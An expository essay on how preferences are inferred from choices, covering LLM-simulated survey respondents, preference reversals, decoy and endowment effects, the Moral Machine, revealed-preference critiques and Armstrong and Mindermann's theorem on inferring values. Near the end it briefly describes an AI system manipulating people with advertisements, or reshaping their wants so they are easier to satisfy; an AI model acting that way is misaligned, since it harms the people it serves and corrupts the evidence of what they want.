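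Hung and colleagues left out more advanced reasoning models, which work through a question before answering, because they wanted affordable models that respond quickly. Their results are good evidence against replacing people with the models they tested, but don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

The original studies were probably also in the tested models' training data, so the models could have recalled some results instead of predicting them. Hung and colleagues therefore treat the agreement they found as an upper bound. This is reasonable for the same models on new questions, but better models might exceed it.

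### Simulating particular people

Demographic details give little information about an individual, so other researchers have given models much more about each person. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built simulated versions of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors, using up to 1,000 posts and comments from each. They found 163 cases in which a member had stated a preference between two features, such as two types of screen panel. The system had to predict each preference using only what the member had written earlier.

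The researchers report 87.73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. (They also say that 149 answers were correct, which would be 91%; 87.73% corresponds to 143.) But guessing is a weak benchmark. If most monitor enthusiasts prefer the same panel, a model could do well by always naming it. To show how much the personal posts improved accuracy, the researchers would need to report the system's accuracy without them. They do say that without the posts, the simulated customers all answered in similar ways.

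The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to have each of the 200 simulated customers make 16 conjoint choices. Panel type and resolution were the most important attributes, and the simulated customers preferred 4K screens to sharper 8K ones. The researchers did not ask the real forum members to make the same choices, so nobody knows whether these results are right. The study also left out price, so the preference for 4K may reflect an assumption that an 8K monitor would cost more.

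Kinzinger and Hartmann gave three freely downloadable models up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in a long-running German household survey, then had the models predict the same people's answers to 183 other questions. Near misses earned partial credit on numerical scales, so predicting 6 when the person had answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83%. The best combination of model and method scored 78.8%. However, one of the models scored 65% to 66% with no information about the person, because many questions have an obvious or very common answer.

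Correlation is a better test of individual prediction, because it measures whether a model gives higher answers for the people who gave higher answers themselves. The best correlation was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect and a model that knew nothing about the individuals would score 0. Reasoning before answering had raised that model's correlation from 0.50 but hardly changed its accuracy. This suggests that Hung and colleagues' results could have been different if their study had included reasoning models, though it used a different kind of task.

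Also, only about 4% of the German test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. Many were about migration, housing, work or income, which a model can often infer from someone's job and family situation. That may help explain why an earlier American study by Peng and colleagues, which tested many psychological and behavioural outcomes, had much weaker results. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that in that study, simulations based on a full personal history were 74.8% accurate, while those based on basic demographics were 74.6% accurate. The average correlation was only about 0.20. For 154 of the 164 outcomes, the simulated people also varied less than the real people.

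Long interviews seem to help more. Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans using transcripts of two-hour interviews, and compared each simulation's accuracy with how consistently the person repeated her own answers two weeks later. On questions from a standard social survey, the simulations reached 83% of the person's own consistency, versus 74% for simulations that used only demographics. If a person repeated 80% of her answers, for example, a simulation at 83% of that consistency would match about 66% of them. The simulations were less accurate for decisions than for stated opinions. On economic games, in which people make decisions about money, Kinzinger and Hartmann quote a figure from this work of 66% of the person's own consistency.

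Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a method by M. Wang and colleagues that combines a smaller human survey with answers from a language model, using the human data to correct the model's errors. In two conjoint studies, it reduced the human data needed by 25% to 80%. This could make surveys much cheaper, but the method corrects the model only towards what people say, so if respondents overstate what they would pay, the combined estimate will be too high.

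## When answers depend on the options and the wording

Psychologists have found that a person's ranking of options often changes with the question, and many of them conclude that people construct some of their preferences while they are answering. The methods described so far generally assume that people have preferences before anyone asks about them, and that choices and prices reveal the same ranking. Saying that a survey respondent overstates what she would pay, for example, assumes that there is a true amount.

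### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Consider two bets with almost the same average payoff:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (worth $3.95 on average)
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (worth $3.94 on average)

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) suspected that people focus most on the probabilities when they choose between bets, and on the amounts of money when they price one. If so, many people would choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher, a pattern economists call a preference reversal.

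The psychologists tested this in three experiments with students, who first chose between pairs of similar bets and later priced each bet separately.

| Experiment | Students | Price they named | Real bets? | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price | No | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price | No | 51% | 27% |
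| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price | Yes | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose that kind of bet. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet. They weren't indifferent, since they rated the strength of these choices an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Carelessness alone doesn't explain the reversals well either, because it should have made the rates in the last two columns more similar.

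Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards too little, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot above the safe bet (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03). The amounts they could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

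Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student about his answers. He had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550 points and the safe bet at 400 each time. The safe bet's prize was 400 points, so he had deducted nothing for the chance of losing. If he had been willing to buy at his own prices, a dealer could have sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet he preferred, and bought that back for 400, leaving him with no bet and 150 points fewer.

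The students still reversed their preferences in the third experiment, where the researchers paid winnings in real money, used the random-price procedure that makes truthful pricing worthwhile, and reminded students of their earlier answers before accepting a final one. These conditions gave the students a reason to think carefully, which economists suspected they had lacked. Lichtenstein and Slovic report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino customers in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, even for bets that would lose money on average.

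The economists David Grether and Charles Plott made the best-known attempt to get rid of the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". The possible explanations they listed included weak incentives, indifference, and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, whom students might suspect of hiding the real purpose. But students reversed 70% of their safe-bet choices when money was at stake, compared with 56% when the bets were imaginary.

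Practice reduced preference reversals, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other, more than monetary incentives did. Cox and Grether, in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in repeated auctions with feedback. Reversals appeared in the first round, but after five rounds people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. The auctions may have helped people discover what the bets were worth to them, or people may have adjusted their bids after seeing the market price. Either way, a survey that asks about an unfamiliar good only once resembles the first round, because respondents have had no practice or feedback.

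### The decoy effect

A ranking can also depend on which options are available. Suppose a shop sells six-packs of two beers, with quality ratings out of 100 from a blind tasting, and then adds a third:

| | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Beer A | $1.80 | 50 |
| Beer B | $2.60 | 70 |
| Beer C (the decoy) | $1.80 | 40 |

Suppose a shop sells beers A and B, then adds beer C, which costs the same as A but is worse. Hardly anybody should buy C, and adding it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) found that decoys like C made people more likely to choose the option that was clearly better than the decoy. The 153 business students in the study made choices like this one for beer, cars, restaurants, lotteries, film and television sets. Adding a decoy raised one car's share from 44% to 66%. The average increase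 across all the products was about 9 percentage points, although people chose the decoys only about 2% of the time.

When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only 3 points, perhaps because they remembered their earlier answers. Even a small increase is a problem for random utility models, in which a new option can never make an existing one more popular.

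One possible explanation is that beer C widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so B's lead over A seems smaller. But decoys that widened the range even further didn't work any better. Another is that A is obviously better than C, which gives people an easy reason to choose A.

Marketing researchers reported dozens of further examples, nearly all with products described by numbers. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) then reported no decoy effect in any of 19 studies where people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one feature without a number. In one study, people tasted cherry and grape drinks. Adding a watered-down grape drink appeared to reduce the ordinary grape drink's share from 53% to 39%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

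They also tested the role of numbers directly, by presenting the same options in two ways:

| | Share choosing the target without the decoy | Share with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Gambles, with the chance of winning as a number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, with the chance shown on a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions, with picture quality as a number | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions, with quality shown by a photo | 53% | 35% |

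When they repeated the television study with about 4,000 internet users, the drop in the last row did not recur, but the decoy again worked only when the televisions were described with numbers. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, only 11 of which reliably succeeded. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect smaller.

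Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is worse than the target and don't already strongly prefer one of the main options. This is reasonable, but it implies that the effect should be weak in many real shops. It may still occur there, since sales rose when an online subscription service encouraged randomly chosen creators to offer a decoy plan.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect. Suppose beers A (the target) and B each have half the market, and adding the decoy leaves A with 48%, B with 42% and the decoy with 10%. A has gained relative to B, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but its own share has fallen, as random utility models allow. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found robust changes in relative shares but only weak increases in the target's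 own share. Another meta-analysis, *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys raised the target's own share only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

The failed replications are more reassuring for studies of supermarket purchases than for conjoint analysis. A typical conjoint task describes products in a table of numbers and short phrases, and the decoy effect is strongest when products are described with numbers. Researchers who use conjoint analysis to predict purchases in a shop could therefore measure an effect that hardly exists in the shop.

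### Buyers, sellers and arbitrary numbers

According to standard theory, willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) should be almost equal for a cheap good with close substitutes, such as a coffee mug. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to a random half of the people in a room and let them trade. About half of the people who valued mugs most should have started without one, so about half the mugs should have changed hands. The first mug market had 22 mugs, so they expected 11 trades, but each round produced between one and four. In another experiment, the median seller wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

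Sellers start out wealthier than buyers because they already own a mug, which might explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore added a third group, called choosers, who did not own a mug but could choose between a mug and a sum of money. Choosers and sellers faced the same outcomes, going home with either a mug or cash. But the median seller wanted $7.12 and the median chooser only $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87. Kahneman and colleagues attribute the gap to loss aversion, because sellers experience giving up the mug as a loss, while choosers see it as a possible gain.

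The gap extends beyond mugs. Across studies, willingness to accept averages about three times willingness to pay, and about six times for environmental goods. The gap is smaller for ordinary goods and for people experienced in buying them. Plott and Zeiler (2005) removed the gap for mugs by training people thoroughly in the pricing procedure, so some of it may come from misunderstanding the procedure or from a habit of asking high and offering low.

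Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed that the most people will pay for a product can depend on an unrelated number. They presented 55 business students with six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students turned the last two digits of their social security numbers into a price and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that their answers could lead to a real purchase. For a cordless keyboard, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

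The students were still consistent in other ways. Nearly all valued the keyboard more than a trackball, and the better bottle of wine more than the cheaper one. In a related experiment, people who first considered a higher payment for listening to an unpleasant noise then demanded more money to listen. But people demanded more for longer noises whichever payment they had considered. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness", because the differences between a person's valuations made sense even though their overall level was partly accidental. Someone with such valuations could pass a test like the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), as long as the initial number affected all her choices in the same way.

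Anchoring on arbitrary numbers has proved less reliable than the first studies suggested. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) found only weak effects for ordinary goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The keyboard result is probably an extreme case. Anchoring may matter more in surveys about nature, where people have no usual price to compare with and the researcher has to name an amount.

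### The Moral Machine

The best-known choice experiment on a moral question is the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill. The car's brakes have failed, and it can stay on course or swerve. One outcome might kill two elderly pedestrians, and the other a child in the car. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) analysed almost 40 million such decisions by people in 233 countries and territories.

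The website works like a conjoint study in which the options are groups of potential victims. The scenarios varied nine attributes, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were humans or pets, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers then calculated the average effect of each attribute on the probability of being spared, much as political scientists do with invented candidates.

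People's three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also tended to spare characters of higher status, such as an executive rather than a homeless person, and pedestrians who were obeying the law. They had much weaker preferences for sparing fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers, and for staying on course.

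The enormous sample makes these averages very precise, but it isn't representative. The visitors had chosen to play, and most of those who gave their details were young men with a university education. The averages also depend on the mix of scenarios, as in any conjoint study. A more basic problem is that visitors had to choose a side, even if they thought the victims' age should be irrelevant, and they had no way to express that view.

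Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) gave people a third option, in which the car would treat both sides equally. Most people chose it when the potential victims differed in characteristics such as age, sex or status. Bigman and Gray concluded that the original experiment had made people appear to want inequality. Awad and colleagues defended their method in a published reply.

There is a reasonable case for forcing people to choose. If a car can save only one side, a commitment to equality doesn't settle which side it should save, and a forced choice shows which one people favor. The two results may also be compatible. A gap of 49 points means people spared the young about three times out of four when the sides differed in age. If 60% of people wanted equality and chose at random when forced to choose, the gap could not exceed 40 points. So if most visitors would have preferred equal treatment,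 some of them must have favored the young when equal treatment wasn't an option. They may regard youth as a tie-breaker, or the game may have led them to use an age difference they would otherwise have ignored.

The missing option matters for policy, though, because a carmaker can treat people equally by writing software that ignores their age, or by choosing at random when the numbers are equal. In 2017 a German government ethics commission recommended banning distinctions by age, sex and other personal features in unavoidable accidents. A majority of forced choices in favour of the young does not show that most people would oppose that ban.

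### Moral choices that change from day to day

Even with the same options and wording, people don't always repeat their moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The researchers analysed responses from 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

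On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual answer, depending on the comparison. If someone flipped a coin every time, about 35% would differ. People were least consistent when they judged the patients to be closely matched, as a logit model would predict. Such changes are compatible with a fixed preference and some noise.

But some people also seemed to change how much weight they gave the features. The researchers fitted a separate model to each session and found that a person's models tended to agree slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Among the 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable, the importance of individual features shifted considerably. One type of AI model, trained on each person's own choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 most stable people. For the unstable group,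 its errors also usually increased with time since training.

Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired and taken shortcuts, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues say a system should ignore the later answers if people were taking shortcuts, but follow them if people had worked out their priorities. They think researchers will have to ask people for their reasons, because the choices alone do not show which explanation is right.

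### What a planner should do about a reversal

Suppose a planner has to give a woman either the safe bet or the long shot, and wants to do what is best for her by her own standards. She chooses the safe bet when she sees both, but puts a higher price on the long shot. Economists have proposed several ways to handle such cases.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) would keep only the rankings that no choice situation contradicts. They call A unambiguously better than B if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the wording, the default or the other options. These rankings cannot form a cycle if the person always has to pick something. Suppose apples were unambiguously better than pears, pears better than plums, and plums better than apples. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because a better one would always be available.

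How the rule treats the two bets depends on which situations count. Pricing each bet is not in itself a choice between them. But suppose a researcher promises to let her play whichever bet she prices higher, and she ends up with the long shot. She has then taken each bet when the other was available, so neither is unambiguously better, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The planner can still compare the bets with some amounts of cash. If she always chooses $10 over either bet and either bet over $1, then $10 is better for her than both bets and $1 is worse.

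The same method turns a single willingness to pay into a range. If a shopper would pay $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and $56 after seeing a high one, she is better off buying it for less than $16 and worse off paying more than $56. Between those amounts, the planner can't tell whether buying it makes her better off. The range reflects the evidence accurately, but it can be too wide to be useful, and each new situation can only widen it. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude situations where independent evidence shows that a person misunderstood her options, though the planner then has to decide what counts as a misunderstanding.

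John Beshears and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences people reveal from their normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. The two can differ because people make mistakes, and are more likely to differ when a choice is complicated or unfamiliar, when people passively accept a default, when sellers influence them, or when the consequences are far in the future. To estimate normative preferences, researchers can, for example, study people who have had time to learn, require people to choose actively, or model their mistakes and correct for them.

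A planner who followed this approach would probably give the woman the safe bet. People aren't used to pricing bets, and they seem to start from the prize and adjust too little. In Cox and Grether's auctions, bids moved into line with choices as people gained experience. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) also traced most reversals to people pricing long shots too high compared with their other choices. But someone who believed that people neglect the size of the prize when they choose could use the same approach to recommend the long shot. The correction therefore depends on having the right theory of what people get wrong, and observed choices alone cannot separate mistakes from goals.

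Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) object that people may have no consistent underlying preferences to recover. In their view, economists who correct for mistakes imagine a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that faulty psychology distorts. They ask what would produce those preferences. They describe an imaginary person who never makes an error in reasoning but wants whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. He knows that the display affects his desires. Removing errors would therefore not give him a single preference between cake and fruit.

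This objection is strongest when a person has no further goal that could settle which choice is better. Someone who misreads a price and pays too much has clearly made a mistake. With the two bets, though, the woman may simply care more about safety when she compares them and more about the prize when she thinks about money. If so, the planner is wrong to ask which bet she really prefers.

Sugden proposes judging policies by the opportunities they give people, without requiring their choices to be consistent. On this view, the planner should offer both bets and let the woman pick. That respects her decision, but someone still has to design the menu, and its design can affect what she picks. People also can't choose separately when a decision affects them all. A river can't be clean for only some of the town, and a carmaker has to write its crash rules before anyone knows who will be on the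 road.

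## Why choices alone do not determine values

Suppose a woman's choices never change with the wording of a question or the other options on offer. An observer who recorded all of them could predict her next choice and still be wrong about what she wants. She may have false beliefs, act out of politeness or duty, or have stopped wanting things she could never have. Philosophers and economists have argued about such cases for decades. More recently, AI researchers have shown that even a complete record of a person's behaviour is compatible with any set of goals.

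### Choices depend on beliefs

A hiker drinks from a bottle of weedkiller, thinking it is water. She chose weedkiller over staying thirsty, but she did not prefer it. An observer has to know what she thought was in the bottle to learn anything about her wants from this choice.

The philosopher Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference. His main argument is that choices depend on both beliefs and preferences, as the school-leaver's choice of a nursing degree did, so nobody can infer preferences from choices alone. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman’s Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, restates the argument as the claim that any choice can fit any preference, depending on what the chooser believes.

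Beliefs matter even more when people respond to one another. Suppose two friends can't contact each other, and each must choose between the beach and the museum. One of them loves the beach but goes to the museum because she expects to find her friend there. Her choice reflects her guess about where her friend will be as much as her own preference between the two places.

Economists can reply that beliefs also show up in choices. Suppose the hiker chooses a bet that pays $10 if the bottle contains water over a certain $9. She presumably thinks that water is at least 90% likely. But this assumes that $10 is worth the same to her whatever is in the bottle. If she is about to drink from it, she can spend either sum only if it contains water, so she might take the bet even if she thought water was less than 90% likely.

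In some settings, it is easy to say what people want, so researchers can use choices to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server only wants to win the game. Given that assumption, the researchers could infer from the direction of the serves how players believed each direction affected their chances of winning.

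Knowing about a specific mistake can also help us infer what someone prefers. In an example from *Revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, a man sees a coin land heads six times in a row, then chooses to get blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. After six tails in a row, he chooses the reverse. If he commits the gambler's fallacy, he thinks a change is due and that blueberries have the better odds each time, so he must like them more. If he just enjoys betting on changes, his choices don't show which berries he prefers.

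Hausman accepts that choices can reveal preferences once the chooser's beliefs are known, but he denies that this supports defining preference as choice. Berneman thinks Hausman concedes too much. An investor who wants high returns and correctly identifies the better fund may still buy the other one by mistake or in a panic. An analyst who knew her beliefs and saw the purchase would wrongly conclude that she wanted to earn less.

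### Manners, commitment and welfare

The economist Amartya Sen made famous the example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains why it is a problem for revealed preference theory. The guest chooses an apple over nothing when there are several, but nothing over an apple when only one is left. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, but it isn't confused to want an apple and also not want to look greedy. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

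An economist can restore consistency by treating "taking the last apple" and "taking one of several apples" as different options, which is sensible in this case. But if analysts may always split options like this, nobody can ever fail a consistency test. An analyst could say that the shopper who bought mostly whichever fruit had become expensive wanted apples in week 1 and pears in week 2. Somebody has to decide which differences between situations matter, and they can't determine that from the choices alone.

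In "Rational Fools" (1977), Amartya Sen separated what people choose from what is good for them. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), he described choice as possibly "a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one. Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person who gives to a food bank because other people's hunger upsets her acts from sympathy, and giving makes her feel better. If she gives because she thinks she ought to, even if it leaves her worse off, she acts from commitment.

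In the essay's apple story, a boy invites a friend to choose between a large apple and a small one, and is annoyed when the friend takes the large one. The friend asks which he would have taken, and when he says the small one, the friend replies that he got what he wanted. If the boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing his friend happy, he has nothing to complain about. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it out of good manners while wanting the large one. Peacock, in *Introduction*, thinks the story leaves much about the distinction unclear, but it does show that the same choice can have either motive.

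A household's reason for paying affects how economists can use an estimate of what it would pay. In the Alaska oil spill survey, the median household would have paid about $31 to prevent another spill. If a household would pay because it enjoys knowing the coast is clean, the $31 measures a benefit to that household. If it would pay out of duty, the payment may make it $31 worse off, and the figure is better evidence of what its members think the country should do.

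Some economists would say that the household benefits because doing one's duty is satisfying, and this is often true. Sen replies, as Osmani explains, that people value commitments beyond any satisfaction they get from them, and sometimes make great sacrifices for them. If every motive were defined as a form of satisfaction, no one could act against her own interests, which is hard to believe.

### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

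People also learn to want what they can get. Jon Elster named his 1983 book on the subject *Sour Grapes*, after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to poverty and discrimination in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They seemed not to feel angry about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it as something that could change.

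The more fully people have adjusted to a loss, the smaller it appears when measured by willingness to pay. This is a serious problem, separate from lack of money. For example, a woman who grew up where girls never go to school may sincerely say that she wouldn't want to have gone. An analyst who relied on her answer would value her lost schooling at zero.

But discounting every preference that circumstances have shaped would be a mistake, since very few would remain. A climber who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess has adapted to a misfortune, but her love of chess is still a good reason to give her a chess set. Elster distinguished adjustments that people make without noticing from deliberate efforts to change what they want. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two apart.

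It is also politically dangerous to let officials dismiss a poor woman's views as adapted to her circumstances, because they could then ignore anything she says. A fairer test is to offer people more options and better information, then see whether their preferences last. This test isn't conclusive, because the people who provide the information may also influence what others want.

### Economics without minds

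Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The case for mindless economics* that a theory in standard economics amounts to its testable predictions about choice. They say a brain scan or a questionnaire might inspire a new theory, but the theory adds nothing if it predicts the same choices as the old one. The game theorist Ken Binmore similarly treats the payoffs in a game as a description of what the players would choose. On this view, the hiker, the guest and the girl are no problem for economics, because a utility function only summarises behaviour and does not describe anyone's mind.

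Clarke argues in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics* that economists can reasonably use preferences as shorthand for choices without accepting the more doubtful doctrines that often accompany this idea. The shorthand is enough for many purposes. For example, McFadden could forecast how many people would take the train in San Francisco without knowing whether they enjoyed riding it.

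Predicting behavior from past choices works less well when people's information changes. The hiker's choices show that she drinks from bottles like this one. To predict that she'll stop when she reads the label, an economist needs a model of what she believes and what she is trying to avoid.

Economists also usually go beyond summarising behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has some of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The researchers estimated people's preferences from the cars they owned and traded, and found that lowering this tax and raising the petrol tax would make most citizens better off. A summary of people's purchases cannot support that claim about their lives on its own. *How mindless is standard economics really?* makes a related objection to Gul and Pesendorfer, arguing that standard economics has content that no choice procedure could reveal.

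An AI system that acts for someone can't rely on a summary either. Copying the hiker's choice would kill her, because the bottle contains weedkiller. A system that knows this has to work out what she was trying to achieve.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann asked how far observation alone could take such a system. In Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a person consists of two parts. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all her biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, which is what she does in every possible situation:

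p(R) = π

An observer sees a policy π and wants to infer the reward function R behind it. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Suppose a woman eats lunch at a canteen where the choice is salad or cake. When she orders a day ahead, she always picks salad. When she chooses at the counter, she always picks cake. Each of these explanations fits everything she does:

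| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | Lunch that would suit her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Salad every day | Gives in to cake when she sees it | Always salad |
| Perfect rationality | Salad if ordering ahead, cake at the counter | Picks what she wants most | What she picks now |
| Perfect anti-rationality | Cake if ordering ahead, salad at the counter | Picks what she wants least | The opposite of what she picks now |
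| No goal | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed rule | Either |
| Temptation, reversed | Cake every day | Reverses her wants, then acts as in the first row | Always cake |

Most people would find the first explanation the most sensible, and the third and fifth absurd. But watching more lunches won't rule any of them out, because they all predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. If that observer has no idea which reward function is right, then whatever it does on her behalf, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function.

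Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the planner and the reward function. This doesn't single out the sensible explanation, for two reasons:

- **The absurd explanations are about as short as possible.** Any explanation has to generate the woman's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that simply lists what she does. The rational, anti-rational and goalless explanations need only that program and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever she does".
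- **Reversing an explanation costs almost nothing.** Putting a minus sign in front of both the wants and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. If the first explanation in the table is short, so is the last.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. The sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In the experiment where the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, for example, it would have to explain why the effect was stronger for some products than for others. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the explanation would need extra information to specify whose judgment it used. These arguments are plausible, but the result about reversal doesn't depend on them, because even if the sensible explanation were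 the shortest of all, its opposite would be almost as short.

The proofs require a "reasonable" programming language. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation was a single character, but they would first have to know which explanation was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

To choose between the explanations, an observer needs assumptions about what people want or how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and observation cannot supply them. In the canteen, the observer could assume that the woman wants one of the lunches, that she wants the same one whether or not she orders ahead, and that she chooses better in advance than when the cake is in front of her. Only the first explanation satisfies all three assumptions. Another observer might think that people choose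 better when they can see and smell the food, and would conclude that she wants cake. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would leave the two lunches unranked unless the analyst had a reason to exclude one of the situations.

Asking someone what she wants doesn't avoid the need for assumptions. If she says "I wish I hadn't eaten that cake", her remark is also behaviour, and a perfectly anti-rational person who was glad about the cake would say the same thing. We believe her because we assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want, which is a very good assumption but not one we derived from her choices.

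Evidence about how a person thinks could help determine what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who has an excellent poker hand and does not fold when Bob bets confidently. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If we could see that her reasoning used the cards and not Bob's behaviour, we would know that she wanted the money. But to see that, we would need to be sure which part of her brain represented the cards.

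The theorem does little to undermine ordinary judgments about people, since everyone who makes them already relies on assumptions. Economists who fit a logit model, for example, assume that people choose what they want most, apart from random noise. But the theorem does imply that no AI system, however powerful, could discover human values just by watching people and preferring simple explanations. A system trained on human writing might learn how people usually judge one another's motives, but its developers would still have to decide that it should trust those judgments.

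A system's assumptions matter even more if it can influence the people it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a system might show people manipulative advertisements and infer from their purchases that they really like the products. At the extreme, a system designed to satisfy people's wants could do well by giving them wants that are easier to satisfy.

### Inferring preferences together with mistakes

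Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead trains a system to maximise a reward that its designers have specified. Most inverse methods assume that people choose the best action, apart from random noise. If a woman smokes every day but wishes she could quit, these methods will infer that she wants to smoke.

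A better method would account for specific mistakes people are known to make. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a bias towards the present. In their model, an outcome d steps away is worth 1/(1 + kd) of its immediate value, where a larger k means more impatience. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 now, so a person would rather have $100 today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 now) to $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

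The researchers imagined people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café. Alice probably didn't want doughnuts all along, because another doughnut shop was closer to her starting point. She may have preferred the café but not foreseen that the doughnuts would tempt her. Beth may have taken the longer route because she foresaw the temptation, or because she was heading for a noodle shop along the way and didn't know it was closed.

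The method assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases, given the route a person takes. In one test, a person ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café by the long route on a third. A model that left out present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the third trip as noise. The full model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café.

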